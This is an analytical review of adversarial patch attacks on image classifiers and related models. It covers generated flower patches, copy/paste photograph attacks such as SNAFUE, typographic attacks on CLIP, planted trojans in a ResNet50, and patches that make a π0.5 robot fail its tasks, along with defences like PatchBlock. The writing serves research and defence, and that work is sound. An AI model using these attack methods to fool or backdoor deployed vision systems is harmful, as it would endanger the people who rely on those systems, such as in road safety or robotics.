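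The disguises were imperfect. One patch targeting the "pufferfish" class looked clearly like a crane, and ResNet50 also classified it as a crane when it filled the whole picture. But Casper and colleagues noticed pufferfish-like colours and patterns in it, which might stand out more when the patch is small and the crane's details are hard to see.

### Patches from diffusion models

Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs as the usual image generators. They start from noise and remove it step by step to produce an image, often guided by a text description. *NatADiff* (2025) uses one to attack ImageNet-type classifiers, but it generates whole images instead of patches. It claims a white-box success rate similar to the leading attacks' and much better transfer to other networks. It attributes the better transfer to the diffusion model adding features that several classifiers associate with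 the target class, instead of relying only on one surrogate's gradient.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extends patch attacks beyond classifiers, using diffusion-guided patches against robot-control models, which turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. The patches often made the robot freeze, whether or not the attack had access to the model's gradients. In a control test with unoptimised patches, the robot froze only 25 per cent of the time. This comparison is useful for isolating the effect of optimisation, but it doesn't separate the effects of visible and hidden features.

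A diffusion model can also produce adversarial pictures without any gradient from the target. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) re-examined an earlier attack that prompts the model for a stop sign without some of its defining features, such as a square one. An object detector labels some of the resulting pictures as stop signs even though they no longer look like stop signs to people. The paper found that most of these pictures worked less well when pasted into a street scene than on a black background. The detector labelled one of them a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and missed it in another.

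Their own attack uses language models to revise the text description, place the patch and check the detector's response until the attack succeeds. This repeated checking selects patches that fool the detector, even though the attack does not use gradients to adjust the pixels.

### How natural people found the patches

Doan and colleagues ran two surveys, each with 250 participants, that asked which patches looked natural. One survey mixed three of their flower patches with three patches made by Karmon and colleagues' method and three made by Brown and colleagues'. The flower patches got votes from 90.0 per cent of participants, Brown and colleagues' patches from 12.0 per cent and Karmon and colleagues' from 0.4 per cent. The contrast with coloured noise may have helped the flower patches in this survey, but they got 89.6 per cent in the other, which mixed them with three photographs of real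 flowers. The photographs got 97.2 per cent.

These scores are good, but each survey covered only three flowers. Participants rated the patches in isolation, and a realistic flower may still look strange floating in the corner of a street scene. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers look out of place in some settings.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates natural damage to a traffic sign instead of adding a patch. Thirty-two people rated complete signs, both real and altered, from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), without knowing which method had produced each picture. Real signs averaged only 4.17, with a standard deviation of 1.13. Against this baseline, an altered sign that scored 4 would be nearly as convincing as a real one. The altered signs reportedly came close to that score.

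Other researchers used a model in place of human raters. Casper and colleagues measured realism by Inception-v3's confidence in the disguise class, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Such scores are easy to produce, but the scoring model may be sensitive to the same misleading patterns as the model under attack, so they are poor evidence of what people would notice.

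### The hidden-detail objection

A patch that looks like a flower may fool the classifier because the generator added faint patterns that no real flower has, rather than because of its petals. People can therefore recognise the flower but be wrong about why the patch works.

This is almost certainly what happens with VRAP. The classifier labels the image correctly with the original logo, but incorrectly with a version that differs by at most 16 grey levels per value. Since the two logos look the same to people, the visible logo can't explain the error. Wang and Wang also found that the classifier's heat map concentrated on the altered patch, yet the new label did not match what the logo showed.

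The question is open for Doan and colleagues' flowers. As a control, they pasted 256 real flowers from their training photographs onto 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with each flower covering about 20 per cent of the picture. The average error rate was 30.5 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent without a patch and 24.9 per cent with patches of plain colour. A typical flower therefore has little effect, and neither covering the corner nor a general vulnerability to flowers can explain a targeted success rate of 94 per cent.

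But the control compares random real flowers with generated flowers selected by a search, and a few real flowers might do much better than average. Doan and colleagues rule this out because the results varied so little, with a standard deviation of 0.305 percentage points on the set of 100 pictures. If they tested each flower on the same 100 pictures, 0.305 can't be the spread between flowers. Each flower's error rate would be a whole percentage, and whole numbers with an average of 24.62 have a standard deviation of at least 0.49. The figure may instead be the standard error of the average, in which case the spread between flowers would be about five points and a rare flower could do much better than the rest.

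The flowers may also look like their targets. An artichoke is a flower bud, and pineapples and custard apples have overlapping scales or segments arranged a little like petals. One of the printed patches targeted "vase", and vases often hold flowers. Doan and colleagues say they chose targets at random, but a flower would be a good starting point for several of the examples they show.

Surviving printing or transferring well to other models doesn't prove that a patch works through features a person can see. A pattern that survives a printer and a phone camera can't depend on extremely fine detail, but VRAP's invisible changes also survived printing. Szegedy and colleagues' almost invisible changes often transferred between models.

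A more decisive test would separate the visible flower from the rest of the patch. For each successful generated flower, researchers would find or photograph a real one with the same shape, colours and arrangement of petals, without using the classifier to choose it. Human raters would confirm that the two look alike at the size used in the attack. The researchers would then swap fine detail between patches, for example by blurring each flower and adding back the detail that blurring had removed from another. They would place every version in the same pictures, at the same positions, with the same target label.

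| Patch | Expected success if the visible flower matters | Expected success if hidden detail matters |
|---|---|---|
| Successful generated flower | High | High |
| Matching real flower | High | Low |
| Generated flower with a real flower's fine detail | High | Low |
| Different real flower with the generated flower's fine detail | Low | High |

The exchange is necessary because a matching real flower could fail simply by not matching closely enough. The exchange would miss faint patterns too coarse for the blur to remove, so the researchers would need to repeat it with different amounts of blur. They should also test generated flowers that nobody selected or adjusted. If these often produced the target label too, the cause would be something common to all the generator's pictures, not the search. Mixed results are quite possible, since a classifier can respond to petals and faint patterns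 together.

Casper and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own patches. To test whether the patches worked through their recognisable features or through "hidden motifs", they pasted in photographs of real objects.

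## Photographs pasted in unchanged

Before Casper and colleagues pasted photographs of real objects into pictures, other researchers had been doing so since 2019, mainly to test their ideas about what a network's internal features respond to.

### Baseballs, igloos and traffic lights

In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the features inside InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They ran a million pictures through it and recorded the list of numbers that one layer computed at a random position in each. They arranged these lists on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, then averaged neighbouring lists. For each average, they made a small icon by adjusting an image until it produced roughly those numbers. They also estimated how much each average contributed to the score of every class.

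They then looked for icons that contributed more to "great white shark" than to "grey whale". One seemed to stand for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but it contributed even more to "baseball", apparently because of the ball's red stitching. So they pasted a photograph of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

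Both results would be explained if the classifier adds up the evidence for each class. Suppose the raw scores for the whale picture are 10 for grey whale, 8 for great white shark and 0 for baseball, and a small ball adds 3 to the shark's score and 6 to the baseball's. The shark then has the highest score, 11. A ball with three times the effect adds 9 and 18, which puts the baseball ahead of the shark by 18 to 17. The shark's score starts higher because a picture of a whale at sea already contains much of the evidence for a shark.

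In two other comparisons, adding a round metallic object to "snorkel" pictures shifted the classification towards "scuba diver", and adding noodles to "frying pan" pictures shifted it towards "wok". The metallic object seems to work because the network uses the same features for air tanks and steam locomotives. Carter and colleagues suspect that the noodles work because the training photographs showed them in woks more often than in frying pans.

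The researchers tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches produced the target label in about two in five pictures, or one in two if the attacker could choose the best corner and size. As a control, the researchers pasted in squares of random noise to check that the photographs did more than cover evidence for the original class. The success rates don't apply to arbitrary classes, because all three pairs of classes are closely related and the researchers picked them after studying the map. They warn that many comparisons reveal no such patch.

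Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, took single neurons as their starting point. They used a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes, and searched for a combination of labelled concepts that described where each neuron responded. They scored each description by the overlap between two areas:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

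If a neuron responds strongly at 100 pixels, water covers 80, and 30 pixels belong to both areas, "water" scores 30/150, or 0.2. The search could join up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and it described one neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

These descriptions were loose, with an average score of only 0.099 even with ten concepts, so Mu and Andreas tested some of them by editing pictures. One neuron that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the label changed to "clean room". This worked for most sizes of igloo, except very small ones, but it did not fool the other scene classifiers they tried. Recolouring a swimming hole's water blue changed the label to "grotto" on several networks. Mu and Andreas suggest that errors shared by several networks come from biases in the training data, and that the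 igloo error is a quirk of one network.

They called these edits "copy-paste" adversarial examples. They made the edits by hand and reported no success rates, so the examples show only that such errors exist and that a neuron's description can help find them.

Casper and colleagues chose a source class and a target class, generated several patches, looked for recurring motifs and pasted in photographs of objects that resembled those motifs. The patches that made ResNet50 label bees as flies contained coloured balls, a little like the lamps of a traffic light. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light beside a bee changed the output from "bee" at 55 per cent confidence to "fly" at 97 per cent.

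Generated patches have an advantage over icons here because the attacker can design them for one source class. The patches that made a classifier label bees as flies looked different from those that did the same for traffic lights. Casper and colleagues found no sign that a method modelled on the icons could suggest a useful object for making a classifier mistake one species of elephant for the other.

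The paper shows four of these attacks. Three involved trying at most ten photographs, so the motifs must have been informative. The fourth, on traffic lights, did not reliably work. For each attack, the paper shows only the six source pictures, out of 50, in which the pasted object raised the target's confidence the most. The bee example shows that something in a real traffic light can push the network towards "fly", but not how much of a generated patch's effect comes from its coloured balls.

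### Words on a piece of paper

A pasted photograph can also contain writing. CLIP classifies a picture by converting it and each candidate label into lists of numbers, then choosing the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. Its visual features respond to written words as well as to objects.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) put a note with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. In another example, a picture of a meerkat had "iPod" written over it eight times, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. The technology news site The Decoder reported that CLIP's developer, OpenAI, considered the weakness peculiar to CLIP and attributed it to the model's training on both text and images.

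The attacker needs no gradients, queries or collection of photographs, and can pick the target by writing its name. Unlike the baseball, which has no obvious connection with sharks, the note has the wrong answer written on it, though a person who reads it still sees an apple.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier probably isn't vulnerable in the same way, because it never learned to connect a written word with what the word means. Carter and colleagues found text detectors in InceptionV1, but these helped it recognise classes such as "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". A note on an apple might therefore move the network towards "menu", whatever the note says.

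Researchers were still working on defences for CLIP in 2025 and 2026. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes two that leave the model's training unchanged. One, called Dyslexify, switches off the parts of the network that pass information about written text to its final summary of the picture. The other suppresses selected internal features. Both reportedly make typographic attacks less effective, but such interventions can also affect harmless pictures. The continuing work suggests that the problem persisted in CLIP, but it isn't evidence about newer systems that combine vision and language, which may handle written text differently.

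### Searching a quarter of a million photographs

The early copy/paste attacks required a person to study a network's features and guess which object to paste in. SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings, automates this step. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, used it on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of source and target classes, the search goes like this:

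1. Generate 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN, each designed to give any picture of the source class the target label, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run these ten patches through the target network and record the numbers it computes just before the class scores. This list, 512 numbers long for a ResNet18, is the patch's embedding.
3. Compare each of the ten embeddings with those of 265,457 natural images. The attacker only has to compute the natural images' embeddings once, because they are the same for every pair of classes.
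4. Take the 300 natural images most similar to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out any image for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random locations into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability the most.

The natural images include ImageNet's validation photographs and collections of surfaces and materials. The counts given for each source add up to only 245,457, so either the stated total or one of the counts is wrong.

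The comparison in step 3 uses cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_j u_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which measure fur, eyes and wheels. A synthetic patch has the embedding $v=(3,4,0)$, whose length is 5.

| Natural image | Embedding $u$ | $\sum_j u_jv_j$ | Length of $u$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (6, 7, 2) | 46 | 9.43 | 0.98 |
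| Faint, blurry cat | (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Car | (1, 0, 5) | 3 | 5.10 | 0.12 |

The search would rank both cats above the car. It can't separate the two cats, because cosine similarity depends on the mixture of features, not their strength. The blurry cat might have much less effect in an actual picture, which is one reason for the test in step 5.

Casper and colleagues also give less weight to features that vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches. A feature's weight is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, or 0 if this is negative. For example, with only three patches, a feature with values of 2, 4 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so its weight is 0.5. A feature with values of 0, 0 and 6 gets a weight of 0. This weighting favours features that most patches share, and probably filters out some incidental ones.

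A second weighting is meant to make the more effective synthetic patches count for more. It multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a number between 0 and 1. As described, this only removes the least effective patch, whose embedding is multiplied by 0. The others are unaffected, because multiplying an embedding by a positive number doesn't change its cosine similarities, as in the example of the two cats.

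The embeddings save a lot of computation. Pasting every natural image into 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million classifications for each pair of classes. Step 5 takes 15,000, and training the synthetic patches takes about 61,000 more, each with backpropagation. Although the patches it finds are ordinary photographs, SNAFUE is a white-box attack because it needs the network's gradients and internal features.

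Casper and colleagues first tested SNAFUE on nine known copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, including those by Carter and colleagues and the three that had worked in their own earlier experiments. It found photographs that worked for all nine, and in most cases they showed objects like those the earlier researchers had chosen by hand.

### Similar classes, and the control

For a larger test, they took each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the source and the five classes that the network most often confused with it as targets. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. They enlarged each patch to 100 × 100 pixels and pasted it into 256 × 256 pictures, where it covered about 15 per cent of the area.

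Here, a patch's success rate is the share of patched pictures that get the target label, minus the share that get it without a patch. If the network labels 3 of 50 pictures of envelopes as "carton" without a patch, and 30 of them with a photograph of a cat pasted in, the success rate is 27/50, or 54 per cent. The subtraction matters when the two classes are similar, because the network already makes some of these errors without a patch.

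| Patches | Source and target classes | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE, all ten per pair | Similar | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) |
| SNAFUE, best one per pair | Similar | 963 of 5,000 (19.3%) |
| Cut from photographs of the target class | Similar | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, all ten per pair | Clothing to traffic | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

The third row is the control, which tests the obvious approach of pasting in a picture of the target, such as a carton to get the label "carton". Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs and kept the best ones, in the same proportion as SNAFUE does. These patches passed the 50 per cent mark more often than SNAFUE's, so an attacker who only cares about the label could do better with a picture of the target.

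SNAFUE, by contrast, is meant to find pictures that work even though they don't show the target. It does this fairly well, since its patches reached the threshold about two thirds as often as real pictures of the target. The true figure for unexpected objects must be lower, because some patches that nearly show the target get through the filter in step 4. To make the classifier label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, for example, SNAFUE chose photographs of African elephants, which is hardly different from pasting in the target. Casper and colleagues don't report how many of the 3,451 patches are of this kind.

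Another useful control would have been 300 randomly chosen natural images, tested in the same way. Without it, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the synthetic patches and how much from testing 300 photographs and keeping the best ten. In a separate experiment on 100 random pairs, testing more natural images improved the results, but varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference. Casper and colleagues think the number mattered little because the synthetic patches resemble one another. If so, the search may also miss weaknesses that none of the synthetic patches exploit.

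The success rates are probably a little too high. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and the researchers apparently used the same 50 to choose the patches and to measure their success. A patch that did well partly by luck, such as by landing in favourable random positions, was more likely to be one of the ten chosen. The comparison with the control patches is still fair if the researchers screened those in the same way.

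In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one of the ten patches gave at least one source picture the target label. This is weak evidence, because each pair had 500 combinations of patch and picture, and the network tends to confuse the two classes. Some pictures may have been so close to the boundary that almost any patch would have changed their label.

The patches for many pairs have an obvious common theme. Patches showing cats made the network classify envelopes as "carton" and photocopiers as "printer", and patches showing young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute the envelope and tricycle errors to biases in the training data, which is plausible because cats like to sit in boxes and children ride tricycles. Other associations, such as black and white birds with killer whales or red cars with fiddler crabs, probably arise because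 the network represents things with similar colours in a similar way.

For other pairs, people can't tell which feature matters. The patches that made the classifier mistake one breed of brown dog for another contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Using unaltered photographs doesn't guarantee a clear explanation, because the search can select them for a detail that no one would think to look at. An attempt to automate the interpretation, using a captioning program to describe each patch and ChatGPT to summarise the captions, was only partly successful. It worked for the cats and the children, but the summaries left out that the birds were black and white and that the cars were red.

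### Clothing and traffic

Casper and colleagues also tested classes with little in common. They used ten kinds of clothing, including jeans, aprons and sweatshirts, as sources and ten traffic-related classes, including fire engines and street signs, as targets. They chose these with road safety in mind, because clothing often appears with people and a vehicle's vision system has to detect pedestrians.

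Only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the source pictures. The synthetic patches usually did, so patches of this size can make a classifier mistake clothing for traffic. Still, 54 per cent of the natural patches worked on at least one picture, and 87 of the 100 pairs had at least one such patch.

The attack probably works better between similar classes largely because their scores are closer together. An image of an envelope may get a raw score of 10 for "envelope" and 9 for "carton", so a pasted photograph of a cat only has to shift the difference by slightly more than 1 point. A sweatshirt may get 10 for "sweatshirt" and 0 for "fire engine", so the photograph has to shift the difference by more than 10 points. An optimised patch can produce much stronger evidence for the target than an ordinary object can, but SNAFUE can only use images from its collection. Its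 filter makes the task harder by removing the images that look most like the target.

The collection may therefore contain no suitable photograph, or it may contain one that SNAFUE didn't find. Testing every image on a few of these pairs would show which is true. Testing photographs of fire engines and street signs would also be useful, since the report of the clothing test includes no target-class control. These might do poorly too, as pictures of the target did in the 2021 experiments by Casper and colleagues, although those patches were smaller and the researchers hadn't selected the best ones.

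### Looking for implanted trojans

A copy/paste attack can suggest why a network makes an error, but normally nobody knows the true reason. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted errors whose causes they knew. They altered or relabelled a small share of the training pictures and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on them, which gave it 12 trojans (deliberately planted links between a trigger and a wrong label).

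Four of the triggers were small inserted patches, such as a smiley face for the label "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were objects already in a photograph, such as a fork for "cicada". The inserted patches produced their labels in 92 to 98 per cent of test pictures, but the objects in only 31 to 43 per cent.

The researchers then used nine methods, including SNAFUE, to produce ten images for each trojan. For each method, 100 people used the images to try to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. SNAFUE was among the most helpful methods, along with two that generate patches with BigGAN and one that draws an image to raise the target class's score. But with every method, people chose correctly less than half the time, and none of the methods worked for the style triggers.

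Twelve trojans are too few for the exact ranking to mean much. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than searching for an unknown error, since an image only had to look more like the trigger than like any of the seven alternatives. Casper and colleagues suspect that some answers were correct because of such chance resemblances.

In a further test, the researchers added the four inserted patches to SNAFUE's collection of natural images, so that it could have found the exact triggers. It placed only two of the four among its final ten images. The triggers worked in over 90 per cent of pictures and should easily have passed the last step, so SNAFUE probably dropped the other two earlier.

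The filter may explain why SNAFUE found only two of the four triggers, if the researchers used it here as they did in the other experiments. Two of the triggers were universal, and a network that labels anything with a smiley face as "bullfrog" might well give the smiley face itself that label. SNAFUE would then discard it for looking too much like the target. The other two triggers worked only in pictures of one source class, so they could have passed the filter. Casper and colleagues don't say which two SNAFUE found, though knowing this would make the explanation easy to check.

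A follow-up competition was less favourable to SNAFUE. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry used a modified patch generator to beat the first study's best score of 49 per cent. Entrants could also use any method to try to identify four secret triggers, all of them objects, in the same network.

| Target class | Secret trigger | Guess of the entrant who used SNAFUE |
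|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Barrel |
| Coho salmon | Chair | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Boxing gloves |

The other four entries each got three or four right. Two of the wrong guesses made with SNAFUE fit ordinary associations, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The network had probably learned these associations from ordinary photographs. Finding them would be useful in normal debugging, but here they hid the planted ones. Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with a normal one, which helps remove ordinary associations. The result may therefore reflect that comparison as much as a weakness of natural patches. It also depends on how one entrant used SNAFUE and interpreted its images.

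### A second gripper in the picture

An unoptimised picture can sometimes do more harm than an optimised patch. Horiba and colleagues found a case of this while testing a defence on a robot controlled by a model called π0.5. The model isn't a classifier, so an attack succeeds by making the robot fail its task rather than by producing a wrong label.

One attack used a patch optimised to push the robot's movements away from the correct ones, and the other used an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. Each exposure lasted ten consecutive camera frames. Without a patch, the robot completed 54.4 per cent of its tasks.

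| Patch | Tasks completed with 3 exposures (%) | Tasks completed with 10 exposures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 46.8 | 26.0 |
| Gripper picture, not optimised | 30.4 | 4.4 |

The gripper picture did much more damage in both conditions. With ten exposures, it reduced the success rate to below 12.4 per cent, the rate when the optimised patch stayed in view for the whole task.

Horiba and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may be due to the picture's relevance to the task. To pick something up, the robot has to work out where its gripper is in relation to the object, and a second gripper in the image provides false evidence about that. The model may have been especially vulnerable because the researchers had trained it to rely on a single camera, replacing the wrist camera's images with black ones. If the model mistook the pasted gripper for the robot's, each movement could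 have started from the wrong position, and the error could have grown with each step.

The defence detects when a patch is in view and then weakens one internal feature that tends to become active with the patch. With ten exposures, the defence raised the success rate from 4.4 to 33.6 per cent for the gripper picture, but only from 26.0 to 32.4 per cent for the optimised patch. Much of the gripper picture's effect therefore seems to depend on a feature that the defence can identify, though the researchers don't establish whether that feature represents grippers.

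The optimised attack may also have been a weak comparison. It targeted only one component of the robot's movement, and another optimised patch might have done more harm. The pasted gripper could also have hidden something the robot needed to see. To test whether relevance matters, researchers would have to paste in a gripper, an unrelated object such as a shoe, and a blank square, at the same size, in the same positions and for the same frames. If the gripper still did far more damage than the shoe, its relevance to the task would be the most likely cause.

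## What changes when the patch is a natural image

An attacker who pastes in an ordinary photograph can choose the photograph and its position but not the individual pixels. This restriction weakens the patch. It also affects what can be learned about the classifier from its errors and how a defence might detect the attack.

### Three questions about naturalness

The table applies the three questions raised by the cat on the photocopier to the main attacks.

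| Inserted material | Pixels from a photograph? | Patch looks like one? | Whole image could be one? | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster sticker, pasted into a file | No | No | Hardly | Every pixel |
| Toaster sticker, printed and put on a table | No | No | Yes | Every pixel |
| PatchAttack texture | No | In small pieces | Hardly | Texture, crop, position |
| Generated flower | No | Yes | Only if printed | The generator's input |
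| Viewer comments on a video | No | No | No | Position, transparency |
| Photograph pasted in unchanged | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Choice of photograph, sometimes position |

The viewer comments have three negative answers in the table, but people who use those video sites would probably find the comments the least surprising item in it. A patch can therefore look ordinary to people without belonging to the natural-image domain.

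The pasted photograph is the only patch whose pixels came from a camera, though for SNAFUE software had to fill in more than half of them. Casper and colleagues stored each natural patch as a 64 × 64 image and then enlarged it to 100 × 100, so it could be blurrier than its surroundings. It also had a sharp outline almost 400 pixels long. The combined image is therefore unlike most photographs, even when both subjects are ordinary, such as a cat pasted over an envelope.

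All 300 candidate photographs for a pair of classes had the same size, resolution and edges, so the blur and the outline probably don't explain why some worked and others didn't. The difference must come from their content or from luck in where they were placed.

### Choosing a photograph is also a search

SNAFUE picks the most damaging photographs from a large collection rather than changing pixels to fool the classifier. This is still optimisation, but with far fewer options than a freely optimised patch has. Choosing one of 265,457 images amounts to about 18 yes-or-no decisions, since $2^{18}$ is 262,144. A freely optimised patch of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values with 256 levels each, or 98,304 such decisions.

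A larger collection helps, but only slowly. If the photographs' effects on the target's score followed a bell curve, the best of 300 random photographs would lie about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of all 265,457 about 4.6. Testing nearly 900 times as many photographs would therefore increase the best photograph's margin over the average by only about 60 per cent. An attacker who can alter the pixels doesn't depend on finding an effective photograph by chance.

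Selection can also favour photographs that work through a hidden detail rather than their obvious subject. When all ten selected photographs show cats, the cat is a likely cause. But the photographs selected for the attack that made the classifier label damselflies as dragonflies had little visible in common.

A direct test of the explanation would use photographs that played no part in the search. If 100 unscreened pictures of cats shifted the classifier's predictions for envelopes towards "carton" more than 100 unscreened pictures of dogs did, the explanation would no longer depend on ten selected images.

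### Strength, targets and what a success reveals

SNAFUE's photographs were clearly weaker than synthetic patches fitted to the same network, especially between unrelated classes.

Natural-image patches aren't necessarily weaker than a patch optimised for a different network. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested Pintor and colleagues' ten patches on newer classifiers, including two vision transformers.

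| Network | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, patched (%) | Given target label (%) | Given target label, with added noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 76.08 | 29.78 | 46.11 | 78.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70 | 60.85 | 7.04 | 27.72 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.10 | 82.68 | 0.71 | 4.14 |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.74 | 83.71 | 0.67 | 8.93 |

The patches had almost no effect on the transformers until the researchers added random Gaussian noise to the pictures, and even then they rarely produced the target label. Earlier experiments showed that an attacker who optimised a patch on a transformer could do much better. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet18, so their results don't establish how well pasted photographs work on transformers.

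An attacker can optimise a patch for any class, but some classes are much easier targets. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with patches covering 10 per cent of the picture. The attack succeeded in 84 per cent of cases when the target was "teddy bear", 68 per cent for "umbrella", 67 per cent for "balloon", 44 per cent for "tench" and 24 per cent for "throne". Natural patches are limited further, because the collection they come from must contain a photograph with enough of the right features.

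A successful natural patch can be more informative than an optimised one, such as a block of coloured noise. Both show that the network can fail, but the natural patch often also suggests a hypothesis that a person can state and test. The hypothesis that cats make a network mistake envelopes for cartons, for example, is easy to check with new pictures, and the developers could add photographs of cats with envelopes to the training set. Casper and colleagues suggest using their patches for this kind of training and for testing methods that edit a network's associations directly.

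A failed attack with natural patches is weaker evidence that a network is robust than a failed white-box attack that could set every pixel. The image collection may not contain an effective patch, or the search may have missed one. A white-box attack can also fail because its optimiser is poor.

### A wrong association or a second object?

Casper and colleagues argue that natural patches are useful for finding realistic failures. They say that networks in real use often fail on unusual natural features or unusual combinations of them, whereas synthetic features lie outside the range of real pictures. Before counting a pasted photograph as such a failure, we have to check that the classifier made a mistake.

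An ImageNet classifier must give one label even if the picture shows two objects. If someone pastes a baseball over a whale, "baseball" correctly describes part of the picture, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the original photograph was labelled "grey whale".

| Edited picture | Classifier's label | Does the picture show the target? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey whale with a large baseball | Baseball | Yes | Correct report of a second object |
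| Grey whale with a small baseball | Great white shark | No | Wrong association |
| Hippopotamus with an African elephant | Indian elephant | Almost | Second object, wrong species |
| Envelope with a cat | Carton | No | Wrong association |
| Apple with a note reading "iPod" | iPod | Only as a word | Depends on the task |

Because softmax makes the classes compete, the hippopotamus class can lose most of its probability even if its raw score hasn't changed. A classifier trained to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class could report both animals. That would handle patches that add a second object, but "carton" would still be the wrong label for an envelope with a cat on it.

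Casper and colleagues ran a control experiment using pictures of the target class. In many of the successes, the classifier must have correctly identified a second object, so a high success rate doesn't in itself reveal a flaw.

SNAFUE's filter is meant to exclude such cases, but it relies on the network under attack, so a photograph that clearly shows the target will pass if the network fails to recognise it. People would be better judges. Having three people check each of the 3,451 patches that worked on at least half of the pictures would take about 10,000 quick judgements.

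The patch may also hide the original object. A square that takes up 15 per cent of the picture can cover most of a small envelope, so that "envelope" is no longer clearly the right answer. Pasting a blank square in the same positions would show how many labels change for this reason.

Even if an attack passes all these checks and the association really is wrong, the failure may be uncommon in ordinary use. If one envelope photograph in 1,000 includes a cat, and the cat causes an error in half of those, cats add 0.05 percentage points to the error rate for envelopes. The cat must also cause errors when it sits beside the envelope at a normal size, in the same lighting and with no square outline. Casper and colleagues tested only pasted images. Photographing the same envelope with a cat, with a dog and alone would test the association in real scenes.

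The argument for natural patches is partly right. A classifier's wrong association with cats could cause errors without any attacker, whereas the pattern on a toaster sticker will hardly ever appear by accident. But researchers can only identify a possible failure by pasting a photograph into an image. They still have to find out whether it happens in real pictures and how often.

### Defences that look for unusual pixels

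Many defences search for the patch before the classifier processes the picture. They rely on an optimised patch having different pixel statistics from the rest of the scene, which may not be true when the patch is a photograph.

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, measure how closely neighbouring parts of a picture are related. They use mutual information, which is large when knowing one value helps to predict another:

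$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose that every pixel is either dark or light, with equal probability, and that we compare the matching pixels of two neighbouring squares. If matching pixels always agree, the two possible pairs each have a probability of ½, and the mutual information is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If they are unrelated, all four pairs have a probability of ¼, every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information. PatchBlock uses this measure as follows:

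1. It cuts the picture into chunks with a moving window, usually 50 pixels wide, and computes the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours.
2. An isolation forest finds the unusual chunks. This algorithm keeps splitting the data into smaller groups and notes how soon each item ends up alone. With values of 0.20, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30 and 1.10, a random first cut separates the last one 89 per cent of the time. PatchBlock speeds this up by choosing cuts that separate the values well.
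3. It simplifies the suspicious chunks with singular value decomposition, which writes a chunk as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance. PatchBlock keeps enough of them to retain 85 to 90 per cent of the information and drops the rest.

On ImageNet, a patch of the type introduced by Brown and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.45 to 3.0 per cent, and the PatchBlock defence raised it to 68.65 per cent. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 83.85 per cent to 0, and PatchBlock raised it to 77.90 per cent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the defence, but they don't describe any patch designed to evade it. They observed unusually high mutual information around patches, yet they explain the method by saying that patches disrupt the normal relation between neighbours, which would seem to lower mutual information. The isolation forest can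 detect a deviation in either direction.

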